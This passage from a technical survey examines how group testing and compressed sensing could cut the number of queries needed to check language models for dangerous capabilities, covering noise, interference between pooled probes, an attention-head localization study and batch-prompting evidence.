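With noiseless tests, this procedure never misses a present capability, because every pool containing one is positive. Its only possible error is to report an absent capability as present, which happens when every pool containing that capability also contains a present one.

The number of pools needed depends on the chance of such an accident. A pool clears an absent capability if it includes that capability and none of the three present ones, which has a chance of ¼ × (¾)³, or 10.55%. After *T* pools, the capability is still uncleared with probability 0.8945ᵀ. With 97 absent capabilities, the chance of any false alarm is at most 97 × 0.8945ᵀ, which falls below 5% at 68 pools.

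*A Probably Approximately Correct Analysis of Group Testing Algorithms* (Bharadwaja and Murthy, 2024) quotes a simpler formula from earlier work, by which e*k*(1 + δ) ln *n* tests are enough for an error rate of *n*^(−δ), where e is about 2.718. The formula gives 62 tests for a 5% error rate, but it relies on an approximation that is poor when only three capabilities are present. The direct calculation gives a false-alarm chance of up to 10% with 62 pools. Bharadwaja and Murthy also report that long lists need about 23% fewer tests when every capability goes into nearly the same number of pools rather than a random number.

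Sixty-eight is more than three times Hwang's 20, partly because this decoder ignores the positive results. Better decoding can greatly reduce the number of tests. For long lists, Aldridge and colleagues show that fixed pools can come as close to the counting bound as adaptive ones if a small probability of error is allowed and the number present grows no faster than about *n*^0.41. But a fixed design that must never err needs a number of tests that grows roughly with the square of *k*. One lower bound in the survey implies that, for a list of 100 with up to ten capabilities present, such a design needs 100 tests, as many as separate testing. In *When Is Individual Testing Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing?*, Huang and Hwang (2001) proved that no error-free fixed design uses fewer tests than separate testing on lists of up to 16 if up to three items may be positive.

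Underestimating the number of present capabilities leaves the evaluator with a visibly longer list of suspects. If the evaluator plans 68 pools for three present capabilities and there are really six, about four absent ones stay uncleared on average. If there are 20, the pools clear only about four of the 80 absent capabilities, leaving a list of suspects almost as long as the original. No present capability has been missed, but pooling no longer saves tests. In either case, testing the suspects separately removes the false alarms.

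### When pooling stops helping

When more capabilities are present, more pools test positive, so fewer tests rule out any capabilities. The table compares the methods for 3 and 20 present capabilities, assuming noiseless tests and the best pool size for each case.

| Method | Tests with 3 present | Tests with 20 present |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | 18 | 69 |
| Binary splitting | 20 at most | about 74 on average |
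| Dorfman's scheme | about 33 on average | about 82 on average |
| Random fixed pools, 5% false-alarm risk | 68 | 408 |
| Separate testing | 100 | 100 |

Pools of two give the break-even point for adaptive testing. The evaluator first tests a pair of capabilities together. If the result is negative, one test has settled both. If it is positive, the evaluator tests the first capability alone. If that capability is absent, the other must be present, and two tests have settled both. If it is present, two tests have settled only that one, and the other goes back on the list. When each capability is absent with probability *q*, a round uses 2 − *q*² tests on average and settles an average of 1 + *q* capabilities. This beats one test per capability when *q*² + *q* > 1, so *q* must be above about 0.618 and the share present below (3 − √5)/2, or about 38%.

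Ungar showed in *The cutoff point for group testing* (1960) that if each capability is present independently with the same probability of about 38% or more, no adaptive method, whatever its pool sizes, needs fewer tests on average than testing each capability separately. Dorfman's scheme stops saving tests at about 31%. The limit is slightly below Ungar's when the evaluator knows how many capabilities are present and wants a worst-case guarantee. Aldridge and colleagues report a proof that separate testing is then optimal if at least 36.9% of the capabilities are present, and a conjecture that it is optimal from one third.

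Pools fixed in advance reach their limit much sooner. *Individual Testing is Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (2018) proves that if the share of capabilities present stays fixed, however small, while the list grows, no non-adaptive design with fewer tests than capabilities can make the chance of error approach zero. With so few tests, there is likely to be some capability whose every pool contains another present capability, so its own status doesn't affect any result. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Probabilistic Group Testing in General Sparsity Regimes* (2020) extends the result to lists where the share shrinks slowly, and finds separate testing asymptotically optimal once *k* exceeds *n* ln 2/log₂ *n*. For a list of 100 this is about ten, but only as a rough guide, because the theorem is about very long lists. *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (2019)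 shows that choosing pools adaptively restores much of the saving.

These limits apply when the evaluator must find exactly the right set and every capability is equally likely to be present. If a few wrong verdicts are acceptable, fixed pools can still save many tests when only a small share of the capabilities is present. An evaluator with results from an earlier model can also do better than these limits. Suppose two capabilities the earlier model had each have a 95% chance of being present, eight near misses each have a 30% chance, and the other 90 each have a 1% chance. If all 100 were equally likely to be present and the expected number present were the same, the evaluator would need at least about 29 tests on average. With the individual probabilities known, the minimum is about 15. The evaluator gets most of that benefit by testing the first ten capabilities separately and pooling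 the remaining 90.

### Limits on pool size and on reuse

A test is most informative when positive and negative results are equally likely. *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing* (Gandikota, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2018) puts the pool size that achieves this at about (*n*/*k*) ln 2, which is 23 in the running example. Hwang's method uses larger pools of 32 and 64. A prompt could hold 23 short questions, but a model could hardly carry out 23 long cyber tasks in one run.

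If pools can hold at most ρ capabilities, an evaluator needs at least *n*/ρ tests to include every capability once. With a cap of four, that is 25 pools. Splitting a positive pool of four takes two more tests, so finding three capabilities in three different pools takes 31 tests if the evaluator knows there are only three. A pool of four has only an 11% chance of being positive, so its result carries about half as much information as a test equally likely to come out either way. The cap is a bigger problem when the pools are fixed in advance. A result for long lists in the survey by Aldridge and colleagues implies about 40 tests in that case.

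An evaluator may also want to limit how many pools each probe joins, for instance because every use of an unpublished software flaw risks exposing it. Suppose one of *n* items is positive and each item may join at most two pools. Gandikota and colleagues show that a fixed design then needs on the order of √*n* tests, whereas log₂ *n* would be enough without the limit on pools. A grid comes close to this minimum. In their example, nine items are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and each row and each column is tested as a pool. These six tests identify the positive item, which is where the positive row and column meet.

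If the evaluator can use several rounds, an adaptive scheme that tests each capability at most γ times needs about γ*k*(*n*/*k*)^(1/γ) tests. In the running example, this is 100 tests in total if each capability can be tested once, 35 if twice and 29 if three times. Allowing a fourth barely reduces the total, so limiting how often each capability can be tested is a much milder restriction than a small cap on pool size.

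### When a present capability fails to show

All these figures assume noiseless tests, and some efficient designs fail badly when tests are noisy. If at most one of seven capabilities is present, the evaluator can number them in binary from 001 to 111 and set up three pools, one for each binary digit. Each pool contains the capabilities whose numbers have a 1 in that place. Capability 5 is 101, so it belongs to the first and third pools. If it is present, the results are positive, negative, positive, which correspond to 101. Three tests can therefore distinguish eight possibilities (seven capabilities or none), the most the counting bound allows.

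If only capability 5 is present and the first pool wrongly tests negative, the results are 001 and the evaluator reports capability 1. If the third pool wrongly tests negative instead, the results are 100 and the evaluator reports capability 4. Both are valid answers, so nothing indicates an error. With one query per pool and a 30% success rate, the evaluator would correctly identify capability 5 only 9% of the time. They would report capability 1 or 4 in 42% of cases and no capability in 49%. The design also fails if two capabilities are present, since 1 and 4 together produce the same results as 5 alone.

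Evaluators can detect many of these errors by adding three more pools. Each new pool contains the capabilities with a 0 in one of the three places, so every capability now belongs to exactly three of the six pools. If one capability is present and every test is right, exactly three pools are positive, one for each digit. If a test misses that capability, one digit has no positive pool. If a second capability is also present, at least one digit has two positive pools. Aldridge and colleagues describe a decoding method, SAFFRON, that relies on this check.

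The usual remedy for misses is to query the same pool *r* times and count it as positive if any query succeeds. Suppose a probe for an absent capability never succeeds, and a probe for a present one succeeds in 30% of queries, however many other probes share the pool. All *r* queries then fail with probability 0.7ʳ if the pool covers one present capability and 0.7²ʳ if it covers two. Group-testing researchers call this kind of miss dilution noise.

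When a search repeatedly splits a pool in half, the risk of a wrong result grows with each test, because a single false negative sends the search into the wrong half. Every later test in that half is negative, and the search ends at an absent capability, reached purely by elimination. Testing that capability directly catches the mistake, but the search must then be run again.

To keep the chance of any such error below 5% over 20 tests, the evaluator needs 20 × 0.7ʳ ≤ 0.05, which gives *r* = 17. This takes 340 queries in total, while separate testing takes 900 at nine attempts each, or 1,200 if it has to meet the same 5% standard. Stopping the repeats on each pool at the first success would bring the average for binary splitting below 200. If the success rate were lower than 30%, the totals for both methods would rise in about the same proportion.

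Dorfman's scheme can miss a present capability in only two tests, the pooled one and the individual one. With three present capabilities, that makes six chances for a miss, so 14 repeats of each test are enough. The scheme's 35 tests therefore take at most 490 queries.

Cost differs from the number of queries, however, so the next table applies the two cost patterns from the earlier cost model, which counts the setup and every probe in a pool. The table follows binary splitting along its 20-test path and Dorfman's scheme in its worst case, with no early stopping.

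| Method | Repeats per test | Queries | Probe attempts | Cost with setup 9, probe 1 | Cost with setup 1, probe 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate testing | 12 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Dorfman's scheme | 14 | 490 | 1,652 | 6,062 | 15,358 |
| Binary splitting | 17 | 340 | 4,845 | 7,905 | 43,945 |

Binary splitting uses the fewest queries but doesn't have the lowest cost in either column, because its large pools run many probes repeatedly. When setup accounts for most of the cost, Dorfman's smaller pools cost less and cut the total in half. When probes account for most of the cost, as they do in long agent tasks, both methods cost more than testing each capability separately.

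Noise harms the random fixed design most. Its decoder clears a capability after a single negative pool, a rule that never misses a present capability when tests are noiseless. With noise, this rule becomes the main source of misses, because each present capability appears in about 17 of the 68 pools and a false negative in any of them clears it. Keeping the chance of any wrong clearance below 5% takes 18 repeats per pool, or 1,224 queries, slightly more than separate testing. Decoders built for noisy tests tolerate a few negative pools before clearing a capability, so they need fewer repeats.

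There is room for better methods than these. A theorem in the survey by Aldridge and colleagues limits what any design can achieve when noise flips results at a fixed rate. If every pool containing a present capability comes back negative 70% of the time, one query yields at most 0.177 bits. Getting the 17.3 bits needed to single out three capabilities in a hundred then takes roughly 98 queries, compared with 18 for noiseless tests. This minimum is approximate, because the theorem concerns long lists and pools with several present capabilities would come back negative less than 70% of the time, but 340 queries is still well above it.

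If lucky guesses or grading mistakes make 1% of queries on negative pools look positive, an evaluator who counts a single success as a positive result will wrongly mark about 16% of those pools positive after 17 repeats. Requiring two successes reduces these false positives, but the evaluator then needs more repeats to avoid missing real capabilities.

Repeating a query also helps only if each repeat is a fresh chance to succeed. A model might skip the same task every time it appears in a long prompt, or refuse a whole pool because of one alarming question, and 17 repeats would then be no better than one. Medical laboratories have a similar problem when a technician leaves a sample out of a pool. *Robust Non-adaptive Group Testing under Errors in Group Membership Specifications* (Banerjee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting pools whose contents differ from the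 plan, but it requires graded measurements and assumes that only a few pools are affected. An evaluator with only yes-or-no results can shuffle the probes into new pools between repeats, so that the same obstacle is less likely to hide a present capability each time, and can use known capabilities to measure how much the probes interfere with one another.

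## Recovering graded scores from pooled tests

Unlike yes-or-no verdicts, graded results can show how much of a pool of probes the model can solve. For example, a grader might read a combined transcript and report how many probes the model solved, but not which ones. Inferring the separate scores from such totals is a problem in sparse recovery, also called compressed sensing.

Write *x* for the list of *n* capability scores, where a score is the model's average result on a capability's probe, between 0 and 1. In the running example, three scores are 0.3 and the other 97 are 0. The pooling matrix *A* has a row for each of the *m* pools and a column for each capability, with a 1 where the pool contains the capability and a 0 elsewhere. The results are then

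*y* = *Ax* + *e*

where *e* covers everything that makes a pool's result differ from the sum of its separate scores. If *e* is zero, the results are perfectly additive.

Laboratories have a working version of this model. Ghosh, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *A Compressed Sensing Approach to Pooled RT-PCR Testing for COVID-19 Detection*, describe Tapestry, which puts each patient's sample into exactly three pools and estimates every patient's viral load from one round of tests. It needed almost half as many tests as Dorfman's two-round scheme. Mixing samples adds their viral loads, but the machine counts the heating cycles a pool takes to reach a set brightness, and these counts don't add, so Tapestry first converts them into relative loads. *AC-DC* (2020) objects that such methods neglect practical features of the machines, and that the published experiments used controlled concentrations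 of virus. No physical law makes language models' scores add up, so additivity is a much bolder assumption for them.

Researchers who want cheaper tests of language models usually compress the benchmark instead of pooling its items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of benchmark compression, defines it as running a lower-cost subset of the items and estimating the full result from that. This method suits estimating an average score or a ranking, but it is less well suited to finding rare capabilities because it never runs the probes outside the subset.

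### Why fewer pools than capabilities can be enough

With fewer pools than capabilities, infinitely many lists of scores fit the results, so we have to use sparsity to pick out the right one. Suppose only B is present among four capabilities, A, B, C and D, with a score of 0.6. The pools AB, BC and CD return 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and these three results are enough to determine all four scores. Scores cannot be negative, so the zero from CD means that C and D are both 0. The result for BC then gives B = 0.6, and the result for AB gives A = 0.

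We can recover the same scores without ruling out negative ones. Adding *t* to A and C and subtracting it from B and D leaves every total unchanged, so any list of the form (*t*, 0.6 − *t*, *t*, −*t*) fits the totals. The absolute values in the list sum to 0.6 when *t* = 0 and to more for any other *t*. Choosing the list with the smallest sum of absolute values, a method called L1 minimization, therefore gives the right scores.

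These pools cannot reliably identify which capabilities are present when there are two. If A and C both scored 0.6, every pool would return 0.6, and the same would happen if B and D both scored 0.6 instead.

Two lists with at most *k* non-zero scores each can differ in at most 2*k* places. A design can tell all such lists apart if every such difference changes at least one total. According to Ghosh and colleagues, 2*k* measurements can be enough when there is no noise, which would be six in the running example. But that minimum requires measurements that give different weights to different capabilities. With six plain pools, there are only 63 ways to assign a capability to pools, so at least two of the 100 capabilities would be in exactly the same pools and nobody could separate their scores.

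### Keeping the results far apart

If results contain errors, two different lists must also produce clearly different totals. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, express this with the restricted isometry constant δₛ. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖*c*‖² ≤ ‖*Ac*‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖*c*‖²

holds for every list *c* with at most *s* non-zero entries, where ‖*c*‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A small δₛ means that the design neither hides nor inflates any sparse list. Candes and colleagues prove that L1 minimization works if δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2.

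Plain pools fail this test. If each capability joins each pool with probability one half, a list with two entries of 1 gives an average squared total of 1.5, while a list with entries of 1 and −1 gives only 0.5 because the entries partly cancel. Both lists have the same length, so rescaling the results cannot bring δ₂ below 0.5. The same calculation gives at least 0.6 for δ₃ and 0.67 for δ₄, and these values break the condition even when only one capability is present.

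Kueng and Jung (2016) avoid the problem in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* by using a different condition, the null space property. It requires any change that leaves every total the same to be spread over many capabilities. In the four-capability example, that change is (1, −1, 1, −1). Any one entry is smaller in magnitude than the other three combined, so the pools can recover one present capability, but any two entries together only equal the other two, so the pools cannot recover every pair. Kueng and Jung prove that random pools have a strong form of this property, with high probability, once their number exceeds a constant times *k* log(*n*/*k*).

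Any design that recovers every list stably needs at least that order of measurements, *k* log(*n*/*k*), even with unlimited computing power. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) presents this theorem, which it credits to Do Ba and colleagues. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) confirms that the limit covers the usual error guarantee, given below. The limit is consistent with the figure of 2*k*, which applies only when the lists are exactly sparse and the results contain no error.

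In the running example, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 10.5, but the unknown constant in front could make the number of pools needed several times larger. The formula is more useful for comparisons. If the list grew to 1,000 capabilities with three still present, that number would rise by only about two thirds.

### Decoding, and how wrong the scores can be

Let ε be an upper limit on the length of the error *e*. The decoder looks for the scores *z* that make

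‖*z*‖₁ as small as possible, subject to ‖*y* − *Az*‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The lasso puts both aims into one formula and minimizes ‖*y* − *Az*‖²/2*m* + λ‖*z*‖₁, where a larger λ pushes more scores to exactly zero. Kueng and Jung show that non-negative scores permit something simpler, which is to find the non-negative list that fits the results best. Their method, non-negative least squares, needs neither λ nor an estimate of ε.

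*Noisy Signal Recovery via Iterative Reweighted L1-Minimization* (2009) quotes the standard guarantee in a compact form. If δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the recovered list *x̂* satisfies

‖*x* − *x̂*‖ ≤ *C*ε + *C*′‖*x* − *x*ₖ‖₁/√*k*

where *x*ₖ keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. At δ₂ₖ = 0.2, *C* is roughly 8 and *C*′ roughly 4. The first term comes from measurement error and the second from scores that are small but not zero.

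The second term matters when graders give partial credit. Suppose the model earns 1% on each of the 97 capabilities it was supposed to lack. Those scores total 0.97, which makes the second term about 2.3. The three real scores of 0.3 have a Euclidean length of only 0.52, so the guarantee allows an error several times larger than the signal. Decoders usually do much better than this worst case, but an evaluator who wants to rely on the theorem needs grading rules that give a true zero for a failed probe.

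The lasso's penalty also shrinks real scores. In the four-capability example with perfect results, λ = 0.1 gives B = 0.45 instead of 0.6, so an evaluator with a threshold of 0.5 would call B absent. It is safer to use the lasso only to choose which capabilities to keep, and then re-estimate their scores without the penalty.

### When a pool returns a count

Quantitative group testing is the special case in which every capability is either present or absent and a pool returns the number present. In the running example, a pool can return 0, 1, 2 or 3, so *T* pools can produce at most 4ᵀ patterns. Separating all 161,700 possible sets therefore takes at least nine pools, half the 18 that yes-or-no tests need.

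The advantage grows with the number present. For long lists without noise, fixed pools that return counts need on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*)/log *k* tests, fewer than yes-or-no tests by a factor of log *k*. *On a Near-Optimal & Efficient Algorithm for the Sparse Pooled Data Problem* (Hahn-Klimroth, van der Hofstad and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact threshold, which is 2*k*(1 − θ)/θ pools when *k* = *n*^θ. With noticeably fewer pools, the chance of success falls toward zero for any design as the list grows, while with slightly more, some design almost always succeeds.

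Such a design may still be useless if the decoder has to try every possible set of *k* capabilities. Efficient algorithms used to need on the order of *k* ln *n* pools. Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues reduced this to (1 + √θ)/(1 − √θ) times the threshold. They divide the list into compartments and decode them in order, using the scores already recovered to help decode the next compartment. They also add a few small pools to count the positives in each compartment. The table applies these formulas to a list of 100 capabilities.

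| | 3 present | 20 present |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound for yes-or-no tests | 18 | 69 |
| Threshold for pools that return counts | 19 | 21 |
| Efficient algorithm for such pools | 56 | 201 |

The formulas apply to very long lists, so they are only a rough guide here. The 19 in the first column, for example, is too high to be a true minimum, because a count is at least as informative as a yes or no. With 3 present, a computer can check all 161,700 sets in a moment, so the evaluator doesn't need an efficient algorithm. With 20 present, there are far too many sets to check, so decoding is hardest in the case where counts could save the most tests.

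Choosing each pool after seeing earlier results could cut the number of tests by up to another half. *Learning to Ask* (Soleymani and Javidi, 2025) comes close to this saving for small *k*. Its method splits the list into *k* groups, counts the positives in each, and then repeatedly halves every group. At each stage, a transformer trained on solved examples chooses which halves to combine in a query. For three positives, the method needed an average of 1.79 queries per stage, compared with 3.00 for the best earlier method and a theoretical minimum of 1.50. For a list of 96 with three positives, that comes to about 12 queries.

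### What noise does to the saving

Li, Sangwan and colleagues (2026) study unreliable counts in *The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem*. If each count carries random error with variance σ², the number of tests needed becomes of order *k* log(*n*/*k*)/log(1 + *k*/σ²). Small errors require few extra tests. Once σ² is as large as *k*, the denominator is only log 2, so the logarithmic saving disappears.

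Another of their models fits capability tests more closely. Each item present in a pool fails to register with a fixed probability (0.7 in the running example), independently of the others, and absent items never register. The denominator is now a constant that depends on the failure rate and not on how many items are present, so counts again lose their advantage over yes-or-no tests in the order of growth.

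Li and colleagues also give explicit numbers for a simple decoder, which adds up the results of all the pools that contain a capability and reports the *k* capabilities with the highest sums. For 3 capabilities present out of 100, their proof shows that about 252 pools are enough without noise, which is more than separate testing needs. At a failure rate of 0.7, about 2,100 queries are enough, while separate testing takes 900. The decoder probably needs far fewer queries than the proof guarantees, but each pool in this design holds about half the list, so even a few hundred queries would involve thousands of probe attempts.

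A similar contrast appears when the share of capabilities present stays fixed as the list grows. Yes-or-no pools fixed in advance then save no tests over checking each capability separately. *Quantitative Group Testing and Pooled Data in the Linear Regime* (Tan, Pascual Cobo and Venkataramanan, 2024) cites a proof that, without noise, about *n*/log *n* tests are enough for a list of *n* capabilities if each test returns a count. With noise, exact recovery takes at least order *n* log *n* tests, the same order as testing each capability separately with enough repeats to get all of them right.

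### Interference sets a floor

The error *e* has two parts, noise and interference. Noise is the variation from run to run, and averaging *r* runs of a query divides its standard deviation by √*r*. Interference is the gap between a pool's long-run average and the sum of its probes' separate scores. If the model does worse on a probe because of the others in the pool, repeating the query doesn't reduce the error, because the same effect is present in every run.

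Suppose a model has only one of the capabilities in a pool and succeeds at it 30% of the time, and interference shifts the pooled result by 0.1. The combined error is the square root of the squared sampling error plus the squared interference shift.

| Queries per pool | Noise | Interference | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
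| 400 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After about 21 queries interference is the larger part, and the next few hundred achieve almost nothing.

This limits how accurately the scores can be recovered. In a design scaled to fit the theorem, ε is the typical error per measurement. With interference of 0.1, ε never falls below 0.1, so the error bound never falls below roughly 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is far too coarse to tell a score of 0.3 from zero. A better decoder would lower this limit but not remove it. Candes and colleagues point out that even someone who knew in advance which scores were non-zero, and fitted only those, would typically be wrong by about ε.

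The four-capability example shows why. B again scores 0.6 and the others 0, but B's probe now does worse when pooled with C's, so AB, BC and CD return 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The zero from CD means C and D are both 0, so B must be 0.4 and A must be 0.2. These are the only non-negative scores that fit the results exactly, but they include a positive score for A, a capability the model doesn't have.

A more tolerant decoder can remove the false report. The lasso with λ = 0.1 gives A = 0 and B = 0.35. But a model with no interference and real scores of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B would produce the same three results, and the lasso would then report a real capability as zero. No decoder can distinguish the two models from these pools, however often the evaluator repeats them, but testing A alone would distinguish them.

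A missed capability is harder to correct because the pooled test does not flag any capability for a follow-up test. If B's score were 0.2 and interference lowered the results of both its pools by 0.2 each, all three results would be zero and the evaluator would clear all four capabilities.

Shuffling the probes into new pools, as with yes-or-no tests, partly averages out interference that arises only when certain probes are pooled together. It does not help when a probe scores lower whichever probes it is pooled with. Evaluators therefore need to measure how large the interference is and whether it changes with the mix of probes.

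### The cost of modelling interactions

Another option is to estimate the interference along with the scores. If it arises between pairs of probes, the expected result of pool *i* is

Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₗ *a*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢₗ*w*ⱼₗ

where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the pool contains capability *j*, and *w*ⱼₗ is the amount by which capabilities *j* and *l* raise or lower the total when they share a pool. In the last example, *w* for B and C is −0.2.

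A list of 100 capabilities has 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, which brings the number of unknowns to 5,050. If any pair might interact, determining them all takes 5,050 independent measurements, about fifty times as many as testing each capability alone. To use fewer measurements, the evaluator must also assume that only a few pairs interact. With 3 present capabilities and 10 interacting pairs, 13 of the 5,050 values are non-zero, and *k* ln(*n*/*k*) rises from about 10.5 without interactions to about 78. Even this may be too low, because the theorems for random pools assume that the columns of the matrix are independent, and the column for a pair depends on the columns of its two members.

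Small pools add to the problem because each one covers few pairs. A pool of four contains only six, so it takes at least 825 pools to include every pair once.

The second assumption is also less natural than the first. A model could plausibly lack most of the capabilities on a list of hard tasks, but a long prompt might distract it from every probe in the pool, and then nearly all pairs would interact. If the resulting drop in score depends only on the number of probes, the evaluator can estimate it with one extra unknown for each pool size, so it makes sense to look for a common pattern before modelling pairs one by one.

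### An experiment inside language models

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used these methods to look for the attention heads that a capability depends on. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text, and the six Llama and Qwen models in the study each had between 512 and 1,920 of them.

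For each measurement, Bair and colleagues switched off a small random set of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on one task, such as 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Here *x* contains each head's effect on the task, each row of *A* lists the heads switched off in one measurement, and *y* contains the resulting accuracies. They assumed that few heads matter and that the effects of switching off several heads roughly add up, and treated interactions between heads as noise. They then used the lasso to estimate each head's effect and switched off the five heads that appeared most important.

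Accuracy on GSM8K fell by between 23 and 61 percentage points, depending on the model, while the average on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points. The table compares search methods on that model.

| Search method | Evaluations | Change in GSM8K accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove heads one at a time, repeating the search after each choice | 5,120 | −55.4 |
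| Test every head once and take the top five | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Compressed sensing, each head switched off about equally often | 100 | −48.4 |

The saving is smaller than it looks because the figure of 100 evaluations excludes the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 evaluations at each of three rates of switching off heads. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once.

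The method was also better at finding a damaging set of heads than at identifying the top heads from the one-by-one search. With 100 evaluations it recovered on average only a third of that search's top five, and with 300 just over half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads mattered most for mathematics in this model and the rest mattered little, so the two searches ranked the rest differently. This does no harm if the aim is to disable mathematics, but an evaluator who found only half of the dangerous capabilities on a list would have failed.

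Ignoring interactions did not hurt much here. ProxySPEX, which estimates them, caused a drop of 41.9 points after 500 evaluations, and the simpler method caused a drop of 41.1 after 300. ProxySPEX searched only 96 heads in three layers, while Bair and colleagues searched all 1,024. This is evidence that the effects of a model's parts roughly add up when only a few are missing. The study didn't test whether scores add up when several probes share a prompt, because every measurement used a single task.

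Sparsity inside a model also does not imply sparsity among its capabilities. For example, a model could have all 100 capabilities on a list, each relying on its own five attention heads, and pooling would save no queries.

Their results for hazardous knowledge are another reason not to assume the finding carries over. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, switching off up to five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by less than four points in each subject. In the two smaller Llama models, all three subjects shared one or two dominant heads. Switching off just one of these lowered accuracy to about the level of random guessing on both WMDP and MMLU, a general knowledge test in the same format. Those heads seem to handle multiple-choice questions about facts in general, so the three scores are correlated rather than sparse.

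## Building pooled queries and checking whether responses add up

Pooling works only if a capability still shows when its probe shares a query with other probes. No published evaluation appears to have pooled dangerous-capability probes and decoded the results. The closest evidence comes from prompts that contain several ordinary problems and from a system that checks images in pools.

### Where to combine the probes

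An evaluator can put several probes in one prompt and ask for a numbered answer to each. Every probe gets its own result, so there is nothing to decode, but batching saves only the setup that the probes share. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) measured this with three Qwen3 models and 1 to 64 questions per prompt. Batching spread the cost of the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every query) over more questions, while the cost of the questions and answers mostly stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply in the largest batches. An evaluator could instead ask for one combined answer, such as the number of problems solved, but that discards information the model has already produced.

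An evaluator can also build an OR task, which a model can solve with any one of several capabilities. A simulated server might have eight weaknesses, each requiring a different skill to exploit and each giving access to the same hidden file. The combined result is whether the model retrieves the file. If it does, the evaluator can read the transcript to see which weakness the model used, patch it and run the task again.

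Only this design could save whole agent runs, but the saving depends on which routes the model tries. Suppose the model has one of the eight skills and succeeds with it 30% of the time. If it tries every route properly, the task has a 30% success rate and nine runs meet the 4% standard. If it picks one route at random and spends the whole run on it, the success rate is 30%/8, or 3.75%. The evaluator then needs 84 runs, more than the 72 needed to test the eight skills separately.

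Scores on such a task do not add up either. Two independent skills with success rates of 30% give a combined rate of 51%, not 60%. If the model tries every route, the rates can be converted to a scale on which they do add, because

−ln(1 − *P*) = Σ −ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)

where *P* is the success rate of the whole task and *p*ᵢ is the rate for each route alone. Estimating *P* well enough to use this formula takes many runs, so yes-or-no decoding suits these tasks better.

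The evaluator can also run every probe separately and pool only the transcripts for grading. A grader reads several transcripts together and reports whether any shows a success, or how many do. This pooling can't change the model's behaviour, because the model never sees the probes together, but it saves only grading costs. At Hugging Face's prices for PaperBench, grading with the small grading model makes up about 14% of the cost of an attempt, and grading with the stronger one makes up about two thirds.

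Joint grading can introduce errors by the grader. Zhu, Zong and Rossouw (2025) tested a similar task in *How Accurate Are LLMs at Multi-Question Answering on Conversational Transcripts?* They gave GPT-4o transcripts of customer-service calls and asked it 5 to 50 yes-or-no questions about each. Human reviewers checked its answers on 50 transcripts. GPT-4o was right 96% of the time with 5 questions, 95% with 10 and 84% with 50. It also had to cite the line that best supported each answer, and the accuracy of these citations fell from 90% to 75%. Based on these figures, about ten questions at a time seems a reasonable limit for a model grader.

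| Design | What it saves | Where interference can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Several probes in one prompt | Shared setup | The model's work on each probe |
| One task with several routes | Whole runs, if the model tries every route | The model's choice of route |
| Separate runs graded together | Grading | The grader's judgement |

### Several problems in one prompt

Early experiments found that models lose little accuracy when they classify many texts in one prompt. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, gave seven models up to 100 short texts per prompt. Average accuracy was 75.5% for single texts and 72.3% for batches. But when the models had to list the texts that belonged to a given category, instead of labelling each text in turn, accuracy was 32 points lower. This suggests that asking a model which probes in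 a pool it can solve may give unreliable answers.

Mixing different kinds of problem also lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B prompts that combined reasoning problems from several benchmarks. In 82% of comparisons, accuracy was lower than predicted from the models' results on single problems, by an average of 13.5 points. A pool drawn from a list of dangerous capabilities would usually mix problem types too.

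*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, most of them reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. It joined consecutive benchmark questions into one prompt and rotated them so that every question appeared once in each position. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1, with accuracy on shared prompts averaged over several prompt sizes.

| Benchmark | Problems per shared prompt | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in shared prompts |
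|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 to 12 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 3 to 9 | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 2 to 5 | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 2 to 5 | 63.4% | 40.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 2 to 5 | 81.7% | 52.5% |

Smaller models lost far more accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved 54% of the AIME 2024 problems when given one at a time, 35% when given two and 6% when given five. A prompt with five problems therefore produced 0.3 correct answers on average, compared with the 2.7 expected if the model had solved each problem as often as it did when given one at a time.

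Part of such a loss can come from the grading. Pan and colleagues usually extracted answers with fixed rules, using a marker around each answer. When they used a language model for this instead, the small model's score on another mathematics benchmark, AMC23, rose from 36% to 41%. The small model had scored 87.5% on single problems, so most of the loss did not come from how the answers were extracted.

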